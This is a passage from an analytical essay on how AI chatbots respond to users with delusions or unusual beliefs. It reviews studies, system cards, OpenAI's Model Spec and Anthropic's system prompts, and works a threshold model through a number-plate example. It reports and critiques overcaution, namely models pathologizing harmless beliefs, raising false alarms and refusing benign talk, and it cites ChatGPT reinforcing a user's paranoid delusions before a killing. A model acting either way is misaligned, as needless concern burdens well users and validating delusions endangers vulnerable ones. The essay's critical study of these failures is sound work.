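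Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) says GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at nine times the rate for ordinary prompts, but the study measured odds. If, hypothetically, 10% of replies to ordinary prompts got less than the top rating, nine times the odds would mean 50% for psychotic prompts, or five times the rate. With 43 times the odds, the figure would be 83%, about eight times the rate. The results are serious at any plausible baseline.

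The clinicians' objections are less clear, because a reply could get a poor rating either for praising a delusion or for answering a mild suspicion without suggesting help. Shen and colleagues plan to score replies separately on recognising psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging urgency and offering resources, but all four criteria assume that the user is ill.

### Signs of too much caution

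In Aquilina and colleagues' study, while distress was still mild, a delusion raised the odds that a model would direct the user to support to 1.6 times what they were without one. By the last phase, a delusion lowered those odds to about 0.6 times what they were without one. These figures are averages across models, and the drop comes from the smaller open models.

On the evenly paced schedule, Claude Haiku directed 67% of the simulated deluded users to support at their first mildly distressed message, when they felt bad but were still coping, hopeful or joking. The study counts these interventions as successes. In one of them, a cybersecurity consultant told Claude that its foresight about a contract seemed like more than pattern matching, and mentioned getting no sleep and eating cereal for dinner. Claude said the consultant's reliance on Claude was a warning sign.

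That reply is defensible, because the consultant had stopped sleeping and stopped looking after the apartment. But the study included nobody who believed a chatbot was conscious and was otherwise doing fine, so it can't show whether Claude was reacting to the neglect or to the belief.

Claude also dismissed users' emotions more than GPT-5.5 did, scoring 0.71 in delusional conversations compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. This does not seem to have made Claude safer, since GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions about as rarely and intervened about as often. The scores are rough because human raters agreed poorly on which replies were dismissive.

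Some *DelusionEval* scores may reward too much caution. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for "delusional" behaviour, a category that combines four behaviours, but it endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of replies. About two-thirds of its score came from "metaphysical themes", which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Such talk may well have contributed to the harm these users suffered. But a chatbot trained to lower this score with all users might refuse to discuss spirits with a contented medium.

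The models refused to answer most often in the excerpts about metaphysical themes (18.4%), compared with 13.6% in those where the original chatbot had validated feelings about self-harm. The study did not assess whether these refusals were justified.

### False alarms by models that classify

Aquilina and colleagues also had the four open models decide, before each reply, whether the user held delusional beliefs. A "yes" in a conversation without a delusion was a false alarm. Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms in 62% of the turns with at least mild distress. OLMo did so in only 1% but missed 80% of the delusional turns.

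In one false alarm, a former teacher told the chatbot that the doctors had given up on her sick mother's spirit, and that she wanted to try burning sage and lavender oil. Llama-3.1-8B labelled this a "spiritual-messianic" delusion and recommended that the chatbot gently challenge her thinking. The chatbot then asked why she thought the doctors were giving up.

Aquilina and colleagues describe this as an ordinary family conflict in which the daughter wanted to add the remedies to her mother's hospital treatment. But she wrote that she wanted to try them "instead" of the hospital's medicines. If she meant this literally, her mother could be in danger even though the daughter has no delusion. The wrong label may have led the model to question her about the doctors when it should have asked about the medicines.

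The false labels do not seem to have made replies colder overall. With the delusion check and advice on how to respond, the four models' average dismissiveness in conversations without a delusion fell from 0.49 to 0.41. The models also directed users in danger to support in 58% of turns, up from 47%. In delusional conversations, they confirmed delusions less but became more dismissive, from 0.49 to 0.65. These averages combine Llama-3.1-8B with models that made few false alarms, so the effect on the people Llama mislabelled could be worse.

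In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open models a harder task. The models rated the severity and frequency of symptoms from 678 partial transcripts of interviews with 373 people. Most of these people met the criteria for a high risk of psychosis, and the rest were healthy volunteers. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of trained interviewers. The best model overall, Llama-3.3-70B, identified 93% of the interviews that met the criteria for high risk, but also flagged 42% of those that did not.

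Three models took part in both studies.

| Model | Turns wrongly labelled delusional | Delusional turns missed | Interviews wrongly rated high-risk | High-risk interviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 9% | 62% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 16% | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 21% | 63% | 2% |

A false alarm rate depends heavily on the harmless cases in the test, as Qwen's results show. It rarely mistook ordinary distress for a delusion, but it wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the interviews with people who were asked about unusual experiences and didn't meet the criteria. The tasks also differ in other ways, because a high-risk state requires milder symptoms than a delusion does, and some of the people wrongly flagged had met the criteria because of symptoms outside the part of the interview that the models read. Even so, a user who mentions messages on number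 plates has more in common with these interviewees than with someone who is simply upset.

Two experts examined the 15 cases in which the best model's scores were furthest from the interviewers'. In eight, the model had treated an experience within the normal or cultural range as a symptom. For example, a model could give a high score for suspiciousness to someone worried about being bullied. In two others, the experts thought the transcript supported the model's score. Fifteen extreme cases can't show how often each kind of error happens, but they suggest that models mistake ordinary experiences for symptoms even with detailed rating rules.

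The experts also checked a tenth of the best model's summaries. Of these, 2.7% contained a made-up detail that affected the score, usually that an experience was distressing or disrupted the person's life. Such details can make a harmless experience look like an illness, and a human reviewer who read only the summary could not detect them.

Zhu and colleagues found that the best model's false alarm rates differed between ethnic groups by at most about two percentage points. They warn that the interviewers' ratings may be biased, in which case a model that copied the bias would look fair. They did not compare people of different religions.

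### What companies report about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reports progress on both kinds of error. Astra handled test conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger much better than earlier models did. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

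Astra's results suggest that a better model can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, which changing the threshold usually can't. But the harmless requests in OpenAI's comparison cover sensitive topics in general, so a chatbot that has learned to answer a medication question without lecturing might still treat a spirit medium as ill.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

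OpenAI's addendum about the October 2025 update introduced a score for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The score measures misses, so a reply that needlessly urged a well person to see a psychiatrist could pass. A company that reported only this score could make a chatbot more intrusive without the results showing it.

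### The missing test

None of these studies scores a chatbot's replies for unwarranted concern about a harmless odd belief. *DelusionEval* uses only people who were harmed. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, the only people with odd beliefs are simulated users heading toward a crisis. Kirgis and colleagues include scenarios where the user could well be healthy, such as amateur science, but they count every suggestion of outside help as good. Shen and colleagues' ordinary prompts contain no odd beliefs, and neither do the harmless topics listed for the Verily filter. A chatbot that rejected every unusual idea and sent everyone to a psychiatrist could score very well on most of these tests.

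Adding just one more version of each person to Aquilina and colleagues' design would start to fill this gap. The design includes distress with and without a delusion, but not an odd belief without distress. In the new version, the school principal might hear God's whisper each morning, sleep well and enjoy running the school. If a model suggested professional help to this principal as often as to the one in distress, it would be reacting to the belief alone.

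A better test would use messages from real people. Researchers could recruit people like those in UNIQUE's well group, and patients with beliefs on the same themes, and ask both groups to write to a chatbot about their beliefs in their own words. The researchers would then match the conversations for theme, certainty and length, so that a chatbot could do well only by using other evidence, such as fear, lost sleep or a plan.

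The participants should come from many faiths and cultures, and could include a Pentecostal who hears God speak, a Muslim who blames jinn for a run of bad luck, a medium, and someone who feels dead grandparents visit when the family leaves out food for them. The test should also include secular examples, such as an amateur physicist and someone who thinks the government hides UFOs. A group with conventional beliefs would show whether a chatbot asks mediums about their mental health more often than it asks equally healthy churchgoers.

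Each group also needs some real emergencies, such as a believer who says God told them to stop eating. Otherwise, a chatbot that never showed concern would get a perfect score. The researchers should record mild reactions, such as a question about sleep, separately from claims that the user is ill. They should also test long conversations on the actual website or app, and repeat the test after major updates.

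Such a test would have to be fairly large. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot raises false alarms in fewer than 1% of conversations with mediums, researchers would need about 300 such conversations with no false alarms. Testing ten groups this way would take about 3,000 conversations. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 conversations, so it would usually need a larger sample to pass.

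The hardest part may be agreeing on when concern is unwarranted. A clinician might think a question about sleep is sensible, while a medium who is asked it every week might find it insulting. The raters should include clinicians and people who share the belief, and no rater should know which users are patients. Agreement about dismissiveness was poor in Aquilina and colleagues' study, which suggests these raters would need much clearer rules.

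## Which response fits which strength of evidence

A chatbot service can set a separate threshold for each type of response and change its response as it learns more. Under Pauker and Kassirer's rule, each threshold is *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the response's harm to someone who is not in crisis and *B* is its benefit to someone who is.

### Seven responses

The table lists seven responses, roughly from the least to the most intrusive. The ratios of harm to benefit are invented, because nobody has measured them. The last column shows how many times more common the evidence must be among users in crisis than among other users to reach the threshold, assuming that 0.07% of users are in crisis.

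| Response | *H* to *B* | Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to affirm the belief | Not applicable | None | None |
| Ask about sleep, distress and plans | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 1.4 times |
| Voice concern and suggest a trusted person | 1 to 99 | 1% | 14 times |
| Give a crisis line | 1 to 49 | 2% | 29 times |
| Change the model or restrict the conversation | 1 to 19 | 5% | 75 times |
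| Send the conversation to human review | 1 to 9 | 10% | 159 times |
| Contact someone outside | 1 to 3 | 25% | 476 times |

With these numbers, a flag from Verily's crisis filter would justify every response except human review and outside contact, because a flagged message had an 8% chance of being a crisis in the company's own test set.

A chatbot has no grounds for telling any user that number plates carry orders, so it can avoid saying so without judging anyone's health. Declining to affirm a belief can disappoint a user who wanted agreement, and it can insult believers if the chatbot draws attention to its doubts. Someone who asks for help with a prayer, for example, doesn't need a comment on whether God exists.

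A needless question also burdens the user, though only slightly the first time. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) lists sleep disruption, social isolation, stimulant use and earlier psychotic or mood disorders among the circumstances in documented cases, which supports asking about sleep, social contact and drug use. Some people in those cases had no psychiatric history, so a "no" to a question about past illness is only slightly reassuring.

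The answers also have to affect what the chatbot does next. When Aquilina and colleagues had models rate a user's distress before replying, the models confirmed delusions just as often and were no safer in delusional conversations. A check for delusions reduced confirmation only when it came with advice on how to respond.

Voicing concern can make a well person feel judged. Suggesting that the user talk to a trusted person can backfire if that person is the source of the danger, as when a woman's partner is the one tracking her car. Giving a crisis line number only briefly irritates a well user, but people who see the number too often may stop noticing it.

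Changing the model mostly affects users who like the one they chose. If they barely noticed the difference, the threshold for this step could be much lower than 5%. Restrictions do more harm because they stop someone from doing something that may be sensible. A ban also prevents the company from seeing what the user writes next.

Human review intrudes on the privacy of the user and anyone the user has written about. It also takes reviewers' time, so a needless review can delay an urgent one. When a company is deciding whether to contact someone outside, a false alarm harms the user, and a missed threat may harm a potential victim. The company cannot take back what it has told the police, which is another reason for a person to check first.

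### Sympathy without agreement

Aquilina and colleagues use the term "non-collusive empathy" for acknowledging how an experience feels to someone without endorsing the belief behind it, then turning to coping, safety and professional support. They cite a 2014 study by Zangrilli and colleagues in which acute-care psychiatrists asked patients what they believed and how it affected them emotionally. The psychiatrists questioned whether the belief was true only cautiously, because patients who feel challenged may become defensive and stop cooperating.

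Therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis make the same distinction between a feeling and a belief. They typically work with the patient to examine what led to the belief, what else could explain it and how to test it. This takes time and trust, which a chatbot may not have, since a user who feels insulted can close the window.

*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes four ways a psychiatrist could reply to a patient who says that aliens have chosen them for a mission: acknowledge how important the belief is to the patient, deny it, change the subject or play along. Any of the first three may suit a particular patient, but playing along is generally harmful because it can reinforce the delusion. Psychiatrists also use the patient's manner and expression to choose a reply, which a text-only chatbot cannot observe.

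Garcia and colleagues also consider a user who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be right for someone a cartel is really chasing, but it could deepen the fear of someone with paranoid schizophrenia. A chatbot usually can't tell which one it is talking to.

A chatbot can sometimes give advice that is suitable whether a belief is true or delusional. The woman who thinks her former husband has put a tracker on her car could ask a mechanic to check for one and call a domestic violence helpline. She would have evidence if the mechanic found a tracker, and otherwise she would have lost an hour and told someone about her fear. This advice becomes less suitable with repetition, because a fourth inspection after three clean ones would probably feed a delusion.

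Non-collusive empathy suits a chatbot mainly because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. In reply to the remark about number plates, the chatbot might say that feeling addressed by passing cars must be strange, and that it doesn't think the plates are meant for anyone. It might then ask how the person has been sleeping. That reply would be reasonable for the hobbyist, the mourner or the person who is ill.

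### OpenAI's reply about stolen thoughts

OpenAI's published reply to a user who fears that planes are stealing their thoughts is much blunter than the psychiatrists in Zangrilli's study. It says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and calls the user's thoughts "100% your own". But it leaves open what the user saw in the sky, and says that fear of being targeted doesn't mean the user is "crazy".

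There is a case for the flat denial. The user is terrified and has begged to know how to make it stop, so a confident answer may comfort them more than a careful one. The chatbot can also reject this claim without knowing anything about the user's street, unlike a claim about a tracker on a car. After many messages on the subject, a vague reply might seem like agreement.

Telling someone that thoughts can't be inserted into their mind may backfire, because the experience feels real to them. Someone who is certain of it may conclude that the chatbot is ignorant or part of the plot, and then ignore its suggestion to talk to a doctor. OpenAI's post gives no evidence of how frightened users react to this kind of denial. It reports that clinicians helped write ideal responses, but clinicians who rate a transcript can't observe whether a user would have stayed in the conversation.

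OpenAI's own *Model Spec* (2025), in a version published on the same day as the sample reply, includes an example of a gentler approach. A user says that newscasters are reading their thoughts and that this is starting to stress them. The approved reply does not deny the belief. It says, "I can't tell you why the newscasters would be singling you out", and adds that some people notice this kind of symptom under stress. It then suggests a clinician or trusted person and mentions the 988 crisis line.

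That wording has the opposite fault, because a frightened user could take it to mean that the newscasters are singling them out for reasons the chatbot doesn't know. A better reply to either user would state the disagreement once, as the chatbot's own view, and then address the fear: "I don't think anyone can do that to your thoughts, but I can see how frightening this is." This is closer to cautious questioning than the sample reply and less ambiguous than the newscaster example, though it would also need testing with users.

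### What the developers' rules permit

The Model Spec's section on self-harm, delusions and mania has "Root" authority, so businesses and users cannot override it. Models should acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing or building on ungrounded beliefs that could cause distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but the notes mention no change to the rules on delusions.

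Distress is the main threshold in the Model Spec's examples. If a user says only that newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply suggests coincidence and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. This resembles how a cognitive therapist tests a belief, but the reply doesn't ask about sleep or fear. When the user is stressed, the Model Spec rates the same reply as having "minor issues" because it doesn't address the stress.

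In another example, about mania, a user who has not slept for two nights feels closer to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply recommends rest and a talk with a professional or loved one, and provides no flights. The harm to a user who is merely excited is having to search elsewhere. Someone in mania can also find a flight on another website within minutes, so the benefit to them is limited, but even a short delay might help.

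None of the examples about delusions or mania marks a reply as wrong for showing too much concern. The Model Spec does warn against judgment, stigmatization and diagnosis in mental health conversations, and says the model should never quit them. But a model trained on the examples alone would learn much more about missed crises than about false alarms.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and describes the risks of excessive caution as just as real as those of causing harm. Its passage on wellbeing warns against flattery and fostering isolation but doesn't mention delusions. The system prompts, the standing instructions Claude gets before a conversation begins, contain more specific rules.

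Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (November 2026) share their main rule on psychosis. If Claude notices signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis or a similar loss of contact with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share its concerns openly. It can also suggest talking to a professional or someone they trust. Both prompts add that reasonable disagreement with Claude isn't detachment from reality, which should keep Claude from mistaking the retired engineer's defense of his theory of gravity for a sign of psychosis.

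Under the prompts, Claude should also raise concerns kindly, without going back over the conversation. This might reduce the "meta discussion" that users complained about in 2025, although the reminder for long conversations still exists. In ambiguous cases, Claude should try to ensure that the person "is happy and is approaching things in a healthy way". Checking for happiness would be useless with the sleepless woman who wants to sell her flat, because she feels wonderful.

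The Fable prompt tells Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state and not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned. Claude can obey this and still voice concern by discussing what the user has reported, such as five nights without sleep, rather than what illness might explain it.

The Opus prompt has a rule that the Fable prompt lacks. If Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should avoid "safety assessment questions", express its concern directly and offer to provide resources. If the crisis is clear, it can give them at once. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule in the prompt. A series of clinical questions could feel like an interrogation and delay help, and Claude can't send anyone to help, whatever the answers are. But if Claude doesn't ask, it may not find out that someone plans to harm themselves tonight.

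Both companies also have safeguards outside the model's replies. According to its release notes, OpenAI reroutes parts of conversations that show signs of acute distress. Anthropic uses a classifier that displays a banner with helplines, but only for suicide and self-harm. The classifier also flags fiction centred on those subjects, so some novelists will see the banner.

### When other people get involved

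OpenAI bases human review on signs of danger, regardless of what the user believes. According to its post *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company said in the post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

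The threshold for calling the police came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the shooting killed eight people and injured 27. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reviewed them. The company banned the account but told a Canadian minister that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for contacting the police.

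The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that OpenAI then planned more flexible criteria, and that one of its vice presidents said the company would have reported the account under the new rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that a case can qualify even if the user never states a target, a method or a time. This matters for delusional users, who may describe an attack as a purification or a command from God. The looser criteria will also catch more people who are writing fiction. The shooting shows how terrible a miss can be, but not how many harmless people these criteria will expose to the police.

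OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name in advance a friend, relative or carer for the company to notify, who must accept the role. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then aim to decide in under an hour whether to do so. The notification gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

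An alert the user has agreed to in advance is far less harmful than a surprise call, so its threshold could be well below 25%. Delusions and mania don't trigger it, which seems a missed opportunity. A woman with bipolar disorder might want to arrange, while she is well, for her sister to be told if she stops sleeping and starts selling things. People who have never been ill would be unlikely to sign up, so the option would do little for first episodes.

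The table summarizes what triggers each response at the two companies.

| Response | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to affirm | An ungrounded belief that might lead to distress | Signs of psychosis, mania or a similar state |
| Ask questions | Used in the example without distress | Opus 5 avoids safety questions if it suspects a crisis |
| Voice concern or suggest help | A delusion with distress, or prominent signs of mania | The same signs as for declining to affirm |
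| Give a crisis line | A delusion with distress, or risk of suicide or self-harm | A clear crisis; a banner for suicide and self-harm |
| Change the model or restrict help | Acute distress; no flights in the mania example | Distress combined with a request for information usable for self-harm |
| Human review | Planned harm to others; self-harm under Trusted Contact | None described in its post on wellbeing |
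| Contact someone outside | Police for imminent harm to others; a trusted contact for self-harm | None described in its post on wellbeing |

A user with a worsening delusion but no stated plan to hurt anyone depends almost entirely on the model's replies. Filters produce many false flags, which is a good reason not to send every such conversation to a stranger. But the quality of the replies then matters more, and a model that has agreed with the delusion for weeks is in a poor position to detect that it has become dangerous.

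Legal duties seem to leave a similar gap. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported in 2025 that California was moving to require chatbots to flag suicidal users and direct them to emergency help. As described, that requirement would not cover someone who believes that number plates carry orders but has no thoughts of suicide. This is weak evidence about chatbot law in general, because the statute may be broader than the news summary and other places may word their laws differently. Companies could still face lawsuits over delusions, as several of the cases against OpenAI show.

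### One conversation about number plates

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot six times about hidden messages. His chance of being in crisis starts at 0.07%, the same as any user's, and each new fact multiplies the odds. The multipliers are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier facts.

| | New fact | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number plates on his street give him messages | 10 | 0.7% |
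| 2 | They unsettle him, and he has slept badly all week | 2 | 1.4% |
| 3 | His father's funeral was last week, the plates show his father's initials, and his sister is staying with him | 1/4 | 0.3% |
| 4 | Twelve days later, his sister has left, he has not slept for three nights, and the plates say a neighbour poisoned his father | 40 | 12% |
| 5 | He will take a hammer next door tonight to get a confession | 30 | 81% |
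| 6 | His sister is back and has the hammer, and they are driving to a hospital | 1/20 | 17% |

After the first message, the chatbot says it doesn't think the plates are meant for him, and asks how he feels about them and how he is sleeping. The second message takes him just past the 1% threshold, so the chatbot says a bad week like this is worth mentioning to someone he trusts. It doesn't give a crisis line yet. A chatbot following the Model Spec's newscaster example would give one at about this point, but only for use if the person feels unsafe.

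The third message justifies returning to a milder response, even though he still believes the plates carry messages. Grief accounts for the poor sleep, and someone is with him. The chatbot should now talk about his father if he wants to, and stop suggesting that something is wrong, since that would treat mourning as an illness.

By the fourth message, the funeral is no longer enough of an explanation, because the messages have become threatening, he is alone and he has stopped sleeping. The chatbot should say plainly that it is worried, give a crisis line and urge him to call his sister. At these thresholds, the company should also move him to its safest model and send the conversation to a reviewer. OpenAI's published trigger for review would not clearly apply, because he hasn't said he will hurt anyone.

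A ban on safety questions could also do harm here. Asking "Are you thinking of doing anything about your neighbour?" might bring out a user's plan before he acts on it. A rule could allow one direct question like this without allowing a checklist.

The fifth message warrants emergency help, and a reviewer should call the police. Trusted Contact would not cover it, because he threatens someone else. Even if this had been his first message, the chatbot should have responded the same way, without trying milder steps first.

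The sixth message is the hardest to judge. If it is true, the danger has mostly passed, and the reviewer may no longer need the police. But a man who wants everyone to leave him alone might write the same thing. If the message divided the odds by only five, the probability would still be 46%, well above the threshold for outside contact. So a company should be slower to scale back its response after a stated plan than after a bad night's sleep, and should look for confirmation, perhaps from the sister. If the reviewer has already called the police, the police need the new information too.

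### Do mild responses remove the dilemma?

When the evidence of a crisis is weak, a chatbot can largely avoid choosing between false alarms and missed crises, if gentle replies help people in crisis and barely burden everyone else. It can decline to affirm an odd belief and ask one friendly question without deciding whether the user is a spirit medium or a man in the early stages of psychosis.

A mild response carries little risk partly because it has so little effect. Suppose that a gentle question leads one in 20 people in crisis to get help. Among 700 such people in a million users, it would help 35 and leave 665 who needed something stronger. The company would then have fewer hard decisions to make, but for those 665 it would still have to decide when to read private messages or call the police, and either acting or failing to act can do serious harm.

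Repeated concern can also pathologize someone, even when it is kindly expressed each time. A chatbot that asks a spirit medium about her sleep every week asks 52 times a year. If each question does 1/999 as much harm as a useful question does good, a year of them does about 5% as much harm as one useful question does good. The harm may well be greater, since being asked again and again implies that her earlier answers did not count.

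A chatbot can reduce this harm by remembering her answer and asking again only when something changes. It can also ask every user who reports sleepless nights the same question, whether or not they mention spirits, so that the question is about sleep and not her religion. But remembering her answer means storing sensitive information, and some people will resent even the first question.

Critics can also object that neutral replies sound like agreement to someone who is already convinced. Aquilina and colleagues' results support part of this objection, since failures to intervene were associated with accepting the user's premises, not with validating the user's emotions. A chatbot can therefore be warm, as long as it doesn't discuss the plates' next message as if the messages were real. It should state its disagreement early and mention it again if the user seems to have forgotten, but it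 need not argue the point in every reply.

The most serious objection is that a mild reply may fail someone in danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. This case supports the first step, declining to affirm the belief, more than it counts against gentleness. It is impossible to know whether a careful reply would have saved them.

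Still, some people will ignore a kind suggestion to call a friend, and will come to harm. Escalating gradually protects them only if they send another message and the chatbot recognizes what has changed. When a message contains a plan, or suggests that the user is about to leave the conversation to act on a belief, the chatbot should give its strongest justified response at once, because it may not get another chance.
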